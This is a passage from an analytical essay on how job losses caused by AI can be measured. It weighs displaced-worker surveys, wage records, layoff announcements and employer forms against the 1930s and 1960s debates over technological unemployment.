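The earnings figures cover only people who moved from one full-time job to another. The fall from 62 to 49 per cent is the clearest sign that displaced workers were doing worse, since the share with jobs barely changed. The number who lost a job because their position was abolished rose by about 510,000, two-thirds of the increase in long-tenured displaced workers. This rise is not necessarily due to AI, because companies also abolish positions when they merge or cut budgets.

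The supplement is a great improvement on the case studies because it starts from a national sample. It also provides a rough version of the yearly flow that Clague lacked. Its total of 7.4 million displaced workers in three years is about 2.5 million a year, for all causes together. Unlike the supplement, the case studies closely examined each layoff before the interviews began.

Its rules also leave out many of the people AI may affect first. The bureau bases most of its analysis on long-tenured workers, so someone who joined a software company in 2022 and lost the job in 2024 appears only in the overall totals. Employees' median time with their current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026*), so fewer than half had been in their job for less than three years, but such workers make up 55 per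 cent of the displaced. The supplement also excludes self-employed people, so it would not count a freelance translator whose clients all switched to AI as displaced.

The three-year period makes the results harder to interpret. Some people counted in January 2026 had had three years to find another job, and others only a few weeks. If employers had made most of their layoffs late in 2025, the share with new jobs would have been lower even if finding work had become no harder. Consecutive surveys also overlap by a year, so both surveys in the table cover 2023. Someone who lost a job in January 2026 will first appear in the January 2028 survey, and the results will probably be published that August.

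People may also forget or misdate a job they lost three years ago, especially if they soon found another. To check for such errors, Creamer and Coulter compared some workers' accounts of their employment with the company's records. The supplement has no such check. For 2015 to 2017 it found 6.8 million displaced workers, while estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Long-Tenured Displaced Workers* put layoffs and discharges at 57.8 million. Most of the gap comes from differences in definition, because the larger figure includes people dismissed for misconduct and counts a person again each time they lose a job. But the two totals don't show how much of the gap comes from forgetting.

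Small samples make it risky to look for the effects of AI in particular industries. After allowing for households that do not respond, each participating household represents roughly 3,300 others. The estimate of 108,000 long-tenured workers displaced from the information industry, which includes software publishing and the media, is therefore based on only about 35 people in the survey. Their reemployment rate rose from 47 to 77 per cent between the two surveys. Among workers displaced from professional and technical services, the unemployed share rose from 20 to 31 per cent. Depending on the industry chosen, the surveys could be used to argue that AI was or was not harming office workers.

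### Linked wage records

Government wage records solve some of these problems. Employers report each worker's earnings to the state every quarter for unemployment insurance, and researchers can link the reports to follow a person from one employer to the next without finding anyone or relying on memory. The records can cover millions of workers, including those with short tenure, over many years. Researchers can also compare people who lost jobs with similar workers who kept theirs. Tolles could compare the carpet workers' pay only with what they had earned before, although they would probably have received raises had the mill kept them on.

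Wage records generally do not include a worker's occupation or reason for leaving, so researchers usually infer layoffs from a sharp fall in a company's workforce. This works for a closure like Amoskeag's but works badly for the small crew reductions that Jerome called "nibbling away". A company that uses AI to eliminate two jobs in each department might never show a large enough fall to be counted as a layoff. Someone who disappears from one state's records may be unemployed, retired, self-employed or working in another state, so researchers using these records tend to lose track of people who leave, much as the interviewers did in Manchester.

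### Jobs that nobody loses

Every study of this kind starts with people who have lost a job. If AI mainly leads employers to hire less, as some evidence suggests, these studies may miss the people affected.

The refinery in the 1964 study shows how easily this can happen. The company hired nobody for more than three years before its first layoffs, and made more than half of its planned job cuts by not replacing people who left. The Bureau of Labor Statistics traced a sample of the roughly 800 workers the company laid off. If those layoffs made up the rest of the cuts, the refinery eliminated more than 1,600 jobs, and the study could describe what happened to fewer than half of the people affected. The others were applicants the refinery would otherwise have hired, and no company record identifies them.

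Suppose an advertising company has 1,000 copywriters, 15 per cent of whom leave each year. If it adopts AI and stops hiring replacements, it will have about 614 after three years without laying anyone off. There would be nobody to interview in a follow-up of laid-off workers, and the supplement would count no displaced workers, since people who resign for a better job do not meet its definition.

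Clague's formula still works for people looking for their first job if the flow is the number entering the job market each year. If 1.5 million young people enter each year and take two months longer to find work, unemployment rises by 1.5 million × 2/12, or 250,000, even if no one is laid off.

Slower hiring also affects workers who lost their jobs for other reasons. If the 2.5 million people displaced each year took one month longer to find work, about 205,000 more would be unemployed at any time. Some might have worked for a shop that closed because its rent went up. A follow-up would correctly record the rent as the cause of the layoff but miss AI's part in keeping them out of work.

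Young people appear to be finding it harder to get jobs. In the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*, the share of adults under 30 who were not working, partly because they could not find work, rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 15 per cent in 2025, three times the share among older adults. The survey does not establish why.

Researchers could study these people by starting from a list of graduates instead of a list of dismissed workers. They might take everyone who completed a particular course in 2021 or 2026, link them to wage records, and compare how long each year's graduates took to find a first job and how much that job paid. As in Hartford, the result would depend on what had happened to the people missing from the records. The researchers would also have to show that employers had hired fewer graduates because of AI, without a layoff whose cause they could examine.

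## Asking employers and workers why a job ended

Most people who lose a job can give some reason for it, and so can the employer who ended it. American officials have tried asking them several times since 1930. Asking is much cheaper than tracing a workforce, and it yields a stated cause, which unemployment counts and wage records lack. But workers and employers often do not know the cause, and employers may have reasons to misstate it.

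### A line on the census form

The last question enumerators asked about each jobless person on the 1930 unemployment schedule was why he or she was out of a job. The Census Bureau told them to "find out and state the exact reason", and to separate people who had left voluntarily from those discharged by employers or displaced by changes in industry. It expected answers such as the closing of a plant, the completion of a job, a lockout, old age or the introduction of machines, and its sample answers included "Machines introduced".

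The instructions made it unlikely that enumerators would attribute to machines all the job losses they caused. When a mine had shut, the enumerator was to write "Mine closed". If it had shut because a rival with loading machines had undercut it, that answer was accurate but omitted the role of the machines.

Enumerators never asked some displaced workers why their jobs had ended. The bureau expected enumerators to meet people who had been idle for a long time because of new machines, and told them to include these people only if they still expected to find work. Enumerators counted the rest as having no occupation and asked them nothing more. A hand-loader who had given up hope of finding work could therefore leave no record of why his last job had ended.

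The Hoover committee's more general objection to the method was that thousands of enumerators had established the facts by personal inquiry, without checking them against industry records. The Census Bureau's *1930 Census* lists reasons for idleness among the tables from the January 1931 recount in 21 urban areas, when the Depression was well under way. The instructions warned against vague entries such as "slack work" and "no work", but many men laid off that winter probably knew little more than that about why they had lost their jobs.

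That same January, in a memorandum that the Bureau of Labor Statistics later printed, Clague called the worker "a very poor judge" of the reasons for his layoff. A man on an assembly line may see a new machine, but he does not see the order book or a competitor's costs, so Clague wanted researchers to start from the layoff. He also doubted surveys of people registering at employment offices and charities, because researchers could seldom sort those registrants by type of unemployment.

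### What managers and unions told Congress

In October 1955 a subcommittee of Congress's joint economic committee held hearings on automation. Manufacturers presented the new machines as a way to raise output with a slowly growing labour force. Walter Reuther, president of the car workers' union, did not oppose the machines, but he argued that the burden would fall on workers unless employers and the government planned for automation.

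Employers and unions both had something to gain from their answers. Employers wanted to keep Congress from regulating automation and to resist union demands for shorter hours. Unions were bargaining for shorter hours and guaranteed pay, and could support both demands by pointing to machines that did the work of many men.

The timing of the testimony mattered as much as the witnesses' interests. Car makers had record sales in 1955, so a manager could truthfully say that new machinery had put nobody out of work. Clague's firm had been in the same position during the boom. In 1960 the same committee collected written papers under the title *New Views on Automation*. By then manufacturers had been through the recession of 1958 and had laid off many of the people they had kept in 1955. A manager could therefore have said in the first round that a machine bought in 1955 had eliminated no jobs,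 and in the second that it had eliminated many.

Witnesses could also disagree when both were right. Suppose a telephone company announces two years ahead that it will convert an exchange with 200 operators to automatic dialling, after which it will need only 80. In those two years 120 operators leave for other reasons, and the company covers their work with temporary staff. The manager can say that dialling caused no layoffs, and the union can say that it eliminated 120 jobs. A senator could not get the number of technologically unemployed from either answer, because nobody had asked what happened to the temporary staff or to the women who would otherwise have applied for those jobs.

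Congress also could not correct the testimony by adjusting for each witness's interest. John Snyder, who spread the figure of 40,000 lost jobs a week, ran a company that sold automated machinery. This might have led him to play down job losses, or to exaggerate how much labour his machines saved.

### Mass Layoff Statistics

The federal government later set up a system for asking employers about layoffs soon after they happened. When at least 50 workers filed new claims for unemployment insurance against one private employer within five weeks, the state agency contacted the employer to find out whether the layoffs would last 31 days or more. If so, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency asked how many people had lost their jobs, whether the employer expected to recall them, and why it had laid them off.

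Clague had suggested something similar in 1931. He thought that most unemployment from long-run causes eventually took the form of shutdowns, bankruptcies and large layoffs, so researchers might learn most by studying those. The new programme, Mass Layoff Statistics, did this nationwide, with the same questions each time. It started from unemployment insurance claims, so it did not depend on what companies had told the press.

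Employers rarely named automation. In the last quarter of 2012 they reported 1,674 extended layoffs affecting 319,639 workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended mass layoffs, fourth quarter 2012* (2013). The end of seasonal work accounted for 44 per cent of the layoffs and 39 per cent of the workers.

Automation may have eliminated more jobs than employers' and workers' answers suggest. An employer who has lost a contract to a more automated rival will honestly give the lost contract as the reason for a layoff, and Clague's firm would have blamed the slump. Both answers give the immediate cause of the layoff rather than the underlying one, as the miner's "Mine closed" did.

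The threshold also excluded small and gradual layoffs. A company that laid off nine people a week would never have more than 45 claims in any five weeks, so it could lay off 468 workers in a year without a call from the state agency. Nearly two-thirds of the labour-saving changes that managers reported to Jerome saved fewer than ten men each, and the programme would have missed almost all changes of that size unless they coincided with a larger layoff.

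The programme ended because of budget cuts, not because of its quality. On 1 March 2013 President Obama ordered the automatic spending cuts that budget law required. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2013) had to save more than $30 million, 5 per cent of its budget, by the end of September, and eliminated the programme to protect its core statistics. The last figures came out on 21 June, according to the Illinois Department of Employment Security's *Mass Layoffs Data Discontinued* (2013). When companies began to adopt generative AI a decade later, the government no longer regularly asked employers why they made large layoffs.

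### Counting announcements

A private count has largely taken its place in the news. Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which companies hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts announced by US employers and sorts them by the reason employers give. It has counted cuts attributed to AI separately since 2023.

In October 2026 the trade press was quoting 112,713 AI job cuts for the year. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) shows that this figure ran only to the end of July. The newest totals appear in Blumenfeld (2026), *Challenger Report*, and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Subtracting the earlier total from the later ones gives the row for August to October.

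| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 5% |
| January–July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The AI count averaged about 16,000 a month up to July, fell to about 2,900 a month, and then jumped to 21,000 in November, more than 16 times October's figure. The figures jump because a few very large announcements dominate them, not because employers stopped using AI in August and resumed in November.

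One company may have supplied about three-quarters of the announced job cuts attributed to AI in November. Consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio led all states with 15,790. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, had just said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, partly through automation. The three-quarters estimate assumes that nearly all of Ohio's cuts came from that plan and were counted under AI. Some of those jobs will exist for years yet, and many may end through retirement.

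Part of the rise in the share of cuts blamed on AI also comes from a fall in total cuts. Announced cuts fell by 41 per cent between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. More than half of the fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92 per cent to 23,794. Had the total stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share this year would have been 12 per cent instead of 21. That is still well above last year's 5 per cent, so employers are citing AI more often.

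Announcements cover only a small part of job loss, since small businesses do not usually announce layoffs. The Congressional Research Service reported 57.8 million layoffs and discharges for 2015 to 2017, or about 19 million a year, while employers announced 1.2 million cuts in 2025.

### Blaming AI and hiding it

A company has good reason to blame AI for a cut it would have made anyway, because investors may see an AI reorganisation as a sign of good management and falling sales as a sign of bad management. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, attributed the technology industry's cuts in 2025 both to its rapid move into AI and to years of over-hiring. A company cutting jobs for both reasons can choose which one to mention. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast,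 told *Human Resources Director* that talk of AI replacing large numbers of workers did not match the labour data.

Some companies also cut staff because they expect AI to do the work later. If AI can't do it, the company will have to rehire or leave the work undone. AI caused the layoff in one sense, since the managers would not have ordered it otherwise, but it did not take over anyone's job.

Companies can also leave AI out of the reasons they give for job cuts. In November 2025 employers attributed 6,280 cuts to AI, 20,217 to restructuring and 17,140 to the closing of a store, unit or department, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). A bank that merges two departments because software now does half their work can truthfully call this restructuring. A firm that fears a quarrel with its union or customers has good reason to prefer the vaguer word.

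These errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. If AI caused 50,000 of the 692,510 cuts announced so far in 2026, and employers admitted half of these but wrongly blamed AI for about 18 per cent of the other cuts, the count would be about 142,000. It would be the same if AI had caused 250,000 cuts and employers had admitted 57 per cent of them and never blamed AI falsely. Challenger's total is consistent with both scenarios, and the announcements contain nothing that would distinguish them.

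The count is still a useful record of what large employers say and when they say it. Andy Challenger points out in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology firms, cited AI in November. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, more than in any earlier month on record, including November 2008. An economist could use this information to decide which industries to examine next. The count is also faster than the supplement on displaced workers, which takes months or years to record a job loss. The November report appeared on 3 December.

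### The same question on an official form

New York State requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 it added a question to the form asking whether automation or other technological innovation had contributed. Employers who answered yes were to name the technology, such as AI or robots. No employer answered yes in the first months, although companies across the country were citing AI in public announcements at the time.

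The two results may differ because announcements and notices have different readers. Announcements go to investors, who may reward a company for adopting AI. The notice goes to a labour department, which cannot reward the company but might ask further questions, and a lawyer has probably read the form first. A cautious lawyer would tick the box only if a particular system had plainly taken over particular jobs, and by that standard Clague and Kaplan would also have expected very few ticks. The absence of ticks is therefore weak evidence that AI eliminated no jobs in New York.

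### Confidential surveys of firms

Firms face less pressure in the Census Bureau's business surveys, because they answer in confidence and have no layoff to justify. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney and colleagues, 2024) found that firms using AI often used it for tasks workers had previously done, but that few reported cutting employment as a result. A Census Bureau working paper from early 2026 again found that few AI users reported job cuts.

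This is better evidence than the announcements, and it counts against the idea that AI had already caused mass layoffs by then. However, it counts firms rather than jobs. Most firms are small, and a plumbing business with four employees that uses AI to write its invoices has no job to cut. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI and only 20 of them have cut jobs. If those 20 employ 5,000 people each and the other 980 employ ten each, the 20 firms employ 91 per cent of the workers.

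Managers also tend to answer based on total employment. A growing firm that would have hired 30 people, but hired 10 because AI did the rest of the work, will report that employment rose, and its manager would be unlikely to describe the 20 people not hired as a reduction. Firms that cut jobs after losing business to a competitor that used AI will not report those cuts as due to AI, and may never have used it themselves.

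### Asking the workers again

Jeffrey Dixon surveyed workers in August 2026, and about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI. Applied to the roughly 160 million American workers, that share would be 4.8 million people, more than twenty times the 214,218 job cuts that Challenger has attributed to AI since 2023. It would also be about two-thirds of the 7.4 million workers whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted as displaced for any reason between 2023 and 2025.

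Some of the gap arises because workers can include freelance jobs and dismissals at small firms, which the other sources leave out, and may go back further than three years. But it is hard to believe that AI caused two-thirds of American displacement. A more likely explanation is that rare events are hard to measure by asking people about them. If 0.5 per cent of workers had really lost a job to AI and all of them said so, but one in forty of the others also said yes by mistake, the total would be 3 per cent, and five out of six of those yes answers would be wrong.

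Workers can be honest but mistaken when they say they lost their job to AI. Suppose an agency dismisses a copywriter after losing its main client. If she has not seen the accounts but has read a dozen articles about AI and copywriting, AI is a reasonable guess. In 1931, Clague expected the opposite error. He thought that workers displaced by an efficiency drive would come to blame their own shortcomings. Both errors arise because workers have to explain a decision made by someone else, and they choose an explanation that comes easily to mind.

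Repeating the same question could still be useful. If the rate of mistaken answers stayed at about 2.5 per cent while the total rose from 3 to 6 per cent, most of the rise would be real, as with the steady error in the unemployment rate. But the error in these answers probably rises and falls with the news, which is likely to be worst when AI is eliminating the most jobs.

### Would compulsory reports help?

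In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which has not become law. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report regularly to the Labor Department on the people they lay off or hire because of AI, the positions they leave unfilled and the workers they retrain.

Such a law would fix some faults in the present sources by covering companies that make no announcements, applying one definition to all companies, and counting jobs already lost instead of plans for 2030. The item on unfilled positions matters most. The advertising company that shrank from 1,000 copywriters to 614 by not replacing leavers would not appear in layoff statistics, but it could report 386 vacated positions under the law.

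Counting positions the company never created would be much harder. If it had meant to grow to 1,200 copywriters and changed its mind, the extra 200 jobs would have existed only in a plan, perhaps one that a single manager never wrote down. The graduates who would have filled them could not report the loss either, since applicants who hear nothing back cannot tell whether the employer chose someone else, ran out of money or used a chatbot instead.

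Requiring employers to report why they cut jobs would not help if they did not know the cause, and it would give them new reasons to shade their answers. Fewer companies would report AI layoffs if Congress later taxed such layoffs, and more would if it paid to retrain the workers. Even without a tax or subsidy, a public list of companies that replace people with machines would encourage companies to describe these layoffs as "restructuring". An inspector could hardly prove that description false, because that would require knowing what the company would have done without AI. Clague noted in 1931 that firms willing to give figures for one purpose might refuse them for another, and that data became harder to keep confidential as more agencies had access to them.

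A better form would ask for facts that an inspector could check and leave someone else to determine the cause. The employer would state which AI systems it had bought and when, how many people had done each kind of work before and after, how much of that work the company now produced, and how many departing workers it had not replaced. The Labor Department once did something similar for imports. Before it granted special aid to workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition, its investigators checked whether the firm's sales had fallen and whether its customers had switched to foreign suppliers.

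Reports of this kind would let an economist see that a company had halved its copywriting staff three months after buying an AI writing system, while producing as much copy as before. That would be strong evidence that AI had taken over the work. But the reports would not link AI to the job losses at a competing agency that had never bought any AI, lost its clients to the first company and closed. If the agency filed a report before closing, it would show falling sales and no AI systems.

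## Reading the cause from national unemployment figures

The central argument of the automation debate was about why the national unemployment rate had risen. The rate itself doesn't show the cause, whereas employers and workers can at least give a reason for a lost job.

Unemployment was 2.9 per cent in 1953, when the Korean War ended. Each recession pushed the rate up, and each recovery left it higher than the last. It was 4.3 per cent in 1957, about 5 per cent in mid-1959, and 5.6 per cent in mid-1963, more than two years into a new recovery. The blog Conversable Economist quotes a Time article of February 1961 that put much of the blame on automation but conceded that nobody had separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to poor business.

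William McChesney Martin, chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought much of the unemployment was structural and warned in Time's *The Economy* that trying to cure it with massive stimulus would cause inflation. But Arthur Burns, who had advised President Eisenhower, thought most of it was cyclical and would shrink in a good recovery, according to Time's *State of Business*.

Walter Heller, who chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, also blamed weak demand, but thought recovery needed help. When business improves, tax receipts rise faster than government spending, and the Council argued that this "fiscal drag" had stopped each recovery short of full employment. As Herren explains in *The Council of Economic Advisers' View of the Full-Employment Unemployment Rate*, the Council had decided in 1962 that "maximum employment", the goal of a 1946 law, meant 4 per cent unemployment.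 It wanted a large tax cut to reach that rate. When Heller (1963) gave his *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower*, the Council was predicting that the groups with the highest unemployment would gain most.

Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, told the same senators that the tax cut would bring unemployment only a little below 5 per cent. He argued that new technology and other changes had "twisted" the demand for labour. Farms needed fewer workers, while schools, hospitals and laboratories needed more graduates, and workers had not adapted fast enough. He expected employers to run short of skilled people before they hired many unskilled ones. He supported the tax cut but compared it to a ladder with one leg, the missing leg being retraining and similar help. The main federal training programme then cost about a hundredth as much as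 the tax cut.

### Why the same tables served both sides

The evidence economists cited most often was a 1961 staff study for Congress, mainly by Edward Kalachek, which Killingsworth (1979) describes in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*. Kalachek reasoned that if structural change had raised unemployment after 1957, it would have hit blue-collar workers and goods-producing industries hardest. He measured how each group's unemployment had moved with the national rate between 1948 and 1957, then calculated the rate to expect for each group in 1960. For example, if machine operators' unemployment had usually been 1.4 times the national rate, a national rate of 5.6 per cent implied about 7.8 per cent for operators. An actual rate of 9 per cent would have suggested that something was hurting operators in particular. Most of the groups he considered vulnerable to technology had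 lower unemployment than expected.

Killingsworth objected that no structuralist had claimed the trouble began suddenly in mid-1957. This is a serious flaw in the test, because if machines had been displacing operators since 1948, the operators' extra unemployment was already part of the pattern Kalachek treated as normal. The occupational figures were also unreliable, because they classed unemployed people by their last job.

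Killingsworth relied more on schooling, which does not change when a person loses a job. He took the rise in unemployment among the least educated, and its fall among the best educated, as evidence of the twist. But weak demand could produce the same pattern, because employers with many applicants can require a diploma even for work that does not need one.

Workers had also become better educated. Between 1952 and 1965, the share of the labour force with eight years of schooling or less fell from 38 to 23 per cent. A man who had left school at 14 now competed with more high school graduates, even if employers wanted the same skills as before.

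Vacancy figures might have shown whether unemployment came from a shortage of skills or of demand, since only a skills shortage would leave jobs unfilled. But the country had no national count of vacancies. In testimony printed in the U.S. Congress's *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965), Killingsworth instead cited pilot surveys in a few cities, the longest factory working week since the Second World War and record overtime. He admitted that labour shortages only partly explained the long hours.

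He also argued that the official rate missed many Black workers who had stopped looking for jobs. After comparing labor force participation by age and education, he estimated that Black unemployment was about three times the white rate, not twice as in the official figures. The Council could accept this estimate and still expect most of these workers to return to the labor force once employers were hiring.

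### The Triple Revolution

The boldest reading of the figures came from outside the government, in a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution" that 26 people sent to President Johnson in March 1964. They included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the writer Michael Harrington and the student activist Tom Hayden. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

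The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued that industry automated with computers could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, but that most people could buy those goods only if they had jobs. It expected that as machines took the jobs, spending would fall short of what industry could produce, and more people would lose work. The committee thought that neither retraining nor more demand could stop this, and wanted to give people an income whether or not they worked.

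As evidence, the committee noted that output per man-hour had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963. But the economy was recovering from a recession in those years, and output per worker usually jumps during a recovery. The committee also claimed that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts. But 1957 was a business peak and 1962 was a year of high unemployment, so the comparison made private hiring look weak.

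The committee's most important claim was that more than 8 million people wanted work, about twice the official count. Counting the missing 4 million as unemployed would have raised the unemployment rate from 5.5 to roughly 10 per cent. The committee based this partly on falling participation, although participation also falls when more teenagers stay at school and more old people retire. It thought most of those who had given up looking for work would never return, a prediction that a strong rise in demand could test.

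### A year after the tax cut

Congress cut taxes in early 1964. In April 1965 Killingsworth compared the first quarters of 1964 and 1965. Unemployment had fallen from 5.4 to 4.8 per cent, less than halfway to the Council's target. Teenage unemployment was still 14.5 per cent. The Black unemployment rate had risen from 205 to 210 per cent of the white rate. Killingsworth concluded that the people who were already best off had gained most, the opposite of what the Council had predicted.

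Killingsworth's comparison of Black and white workers depends on using the ratio of their unemployment rates. If Black workers made up about 10 per cent of the labour force, as he estimated, the national rates imply that Black unemployment fell from roughly 10.0 to 9.1 per cent and white unemployment from 4.9 to 4.3 per cent. The ratio rose slightly, but the gap narrowed from 5.1 to 4.8 percentage points, and Black workers gained more jobs per hundred people in the labour force. Killingsworth could therefore correctly say that Black workers had fallen further behind, and the Council that they had gained most.

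Later figures were better for the Council. *Technology and the American Economy*, the report of the national commission on automation, gives these unemployment rates for 1965:

| Schooling | Before | After | Fall in points | Fall as share of earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight years or less | 7.6% | 5.9% | 1.7 | 22% |
| High school graduate | 4.8% | 4.1% | 0.7 | 15% |
| College graduate | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.1 | 7% |

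The least educated gained most by either measure. By the end of 1965 national unemployment was 4.1 per cent, well below the level at which Killingsworth had expected it to stop falling. Garth Mangum, the commission's executive secretary, was also wrong when he said at the April hearings that unemployment showed no sign of falling further and would probably rise.

### The automation commission

The idea of a commission predated the tax cut. In July 1963, Senator Jacob Javits introduced a resolution, reprinted by the U.S. Senate, that would have asked a commission to study the relationship between general unemployment and the effects of technical progress on particular jobs. The law that Johnson signed in August 1964 gave the commission one year and also asked it to forecast displacement over the next ten years and suggest how technology could meet needs such as health care and housing.

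The commission's 14 members included two economists, Howard Bowen, the chairman, and Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Union leaders such as Walter Reuther sat with executives such as Edwin Land of Polaroid, and Whitney Young represented civil rights organisations. Thomas Watson of IBM replaced John Snyder, who had spread the figure of 40,000 lost jobs a week. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes the administration's wider reliance on economists for advice about automation, much of it contested and sometimes contradictory.

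The commission first asked whether technical change had sped up. Growth in output per man-hour had risen from about 2 per cent a year before 1945 to 3.2 per cent after 1947, but outside farming it had risen only to 2.5 per cent. A study of 20 major inventions found that the average time from discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 years after 1945. The commission concluded that technical change had sped up, but without a sharp break.

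The commission explained unemployment using the same rule as Kaplan, that output must keep pace with both productivity and the labour force, with an allowance for shorter hours. Output grew by 2.4 per cent a year between 1953 and 1960, and the commission calculated that growth 0.4 percentage points higher would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell. The commission therefore blamed "passive public policy" for the high unemployment that had led to its creation.

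If output growth of 2.8 per cent would have been enough to keep unemployment steady while the labour force grew by 1.5 per cent, output per worker must have risen by only about 1.3 per cent a year. This is well below the postwar trend, even allowing for shorter hours, although the commission listed rising productivity among the causes of unemployment. Such slow growth counts against the idea that a surge of automation was responsible, but it is not conclusive, because half-idle factories also have low output per worker.

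The accounting shows that output grew too slowly, but it could not settle the dispute alone, because Killingsworth could have replied that a shortage of skilled workers would eventually slow output too. The commission's better evidence was that the economy had responded to the tax cut and that the least educated had benefited.

The commission thought that the general level of unemployment depended mainly on demand, but that technology was a major factor in the displacement of particular people. It wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." On average, 3.9 million people were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year. Between a third and a half of these 14.1 million, or 4.7 to 7 million people, had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. The commission could not say how many of them had lost their jobs to technology.

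To explain who stayed unemployed, the commission described the labour market as a queue with the workers most attractive to employers at the front. Technology and schooling affect a person's place in the queue, and demand determines how far down it employers hire. For people at the very back, the commission proposed 500,000 public service jobs, and it asked Congress to study a minimum income. So it rejected Killingsworth's explanation of the rise in unemployment but supported much of what he wanted done about it.

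The members' dissents were mostly about tone. Reuther and two other union leaders, joined by Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, thought the report lacked urgency. Philip Sporn, a power company executive, and Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments thought it undervalued the benefits of technology. Neither group disputed the report's explanation of unemployment.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained in December 1966 that the commission had reached agreement by leaving out the hardest question, and had even avoided the phrase "technological unemployment". The reviewer imagined a commission on the employment of horses reporting in 1907. It would have found steady growth in the number of horses at work, shorter hours and more oats per horse, and would have recommended raising demand. Then cars, lorries and tractors arrived, and no amount of spending could have saved the horses'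 jobs.

The parable shows that demand for a particular kind of labour can fall even as total demand grows. But when spending rose in 1965, employers hired people from the back of the queue, which suggests that American workers were not in the horses' position in 1966.

### What the fall in unemployment proved

Conversable Economist puts unemployment at 5.0 per cent in August 1964, when the law creating the commission passed, and at 3.8 per cent in February 1966, when the report appeared. The commission gave 5.1 and 4.0 per cent. On either set of figures, the fall was strong evidence that more demand could reduce total unemployment. It refuted the prediction that unemployment would stay near 5 per cent and seriously weakened the Triple Revolution committee's claim that the economy could no longer create enough jobs. Employment grew by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965.

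But a low national rate could not show that everyone displaced by machines was back at work, because it left out people who had stopped looking. The number of farmers and farm workers fell by 3.4 million between 1947 and 1964, and coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs in seven years. If 700,000 of these people had stopped looking for work by 1966, counting them as unemployed would have raised the rate from 3.8 to about 4.7 per cent.

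Killingsworth made a broader complaint in 1979. By then many economists were citing the decline to 3.3 per cent in early 1969 as proof that fiscal policy alone could cure unemployment. He estimated how much of the 2.1-point fall since early 1964 had other causes:

| Cause | Reduction in the unemployment rate by 1969 |
|---|---|
| Men in the armed forces, or in college because of the war | 0.9 points |
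| Counting people in certain government job programmes as employed from 1965, and the growth of those programmes | 0.5 points |
| The new definition of unemployment in 1967 | 0.2 points |
| Total | 1.6 points |

These factors account for about three-quarters of the fall. Killingsworth concluded that without them unemployment would not have gone below about 4.9 per cent, almost exactly the rate he had predicted in 1963.

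His reply is persuasive about 1969 but much less so about 1966. The commission reported before the 1967 definition was introduced, and before many of the men whom the war kept out of the labour market by 1969 had left it. Unemployment had already fallen by about 1.6 points, three times the fall that his estimate leaves for the tax cut and everything else to explain. He also noted that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries. That is evidence against crediting the tax cut alone, but war orders are also a form of demand, and they worked in the way the Council said demand would.

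Killingsworth's point about people outside the labour force was stronger. He found that the number of less-educated men in work fell between 1965 and 1969, despite the boom. If many of them had stopped looking for work, the unemployment figures would have left them out. But some of the decline came from older men retiring while younger men stayed at school longer. Separating the two explanations requires knowing how many less-educated men there were in those years, as well as how many had jobs.

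Unemployment rose again as the Vietnam War wound down, and averaged 5.7 million people between 1970 and 1978, double the 1969 figure. By 1978 the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers was himself blaming structural problems for an unemployment rate almost the same as in 1963. Herren notes that later Councils also raised their estimates of the lowest sustainable rate, mostly because the age, sex and education of the labour force had changed. Little of this concerned automation directly. In the 1980s a National Academies panel again found that technology was unlikely to raise total unemployment much, and again complained of poor data on its effects.

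### The earlier war

War had also interrupted the debate of the 1930s, on a much larger scale. Unemployment rose from about 3 per cent in 1929 to 25 per cent in 1933 and stayed above 10 per cent for the rest of the decade. *Economic Growth and Recovery in the United States, 1919-1941* (Field, 2013) shows that these were also years of record productivity growth. Research staff in manufacturing increased from about 6,300 in 1927 to 27,800 in 1940. The railways carried slightly more freight in 1941 than in 1929, with between a quarter and a third fewer workers.

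Field blames the Depression on a collapse in demand, and argues that hard times pushed some industries, the railways above all, to find ways of saving labour. In those industries, unemployment and productivity rose together partly because the slump had encouraged the savings, whereas most writers on technological unemployment assumed that labour-saving came first and caused the unemployment. An economist looking only at the railways could therefore easily have blamed technology for the Depression.

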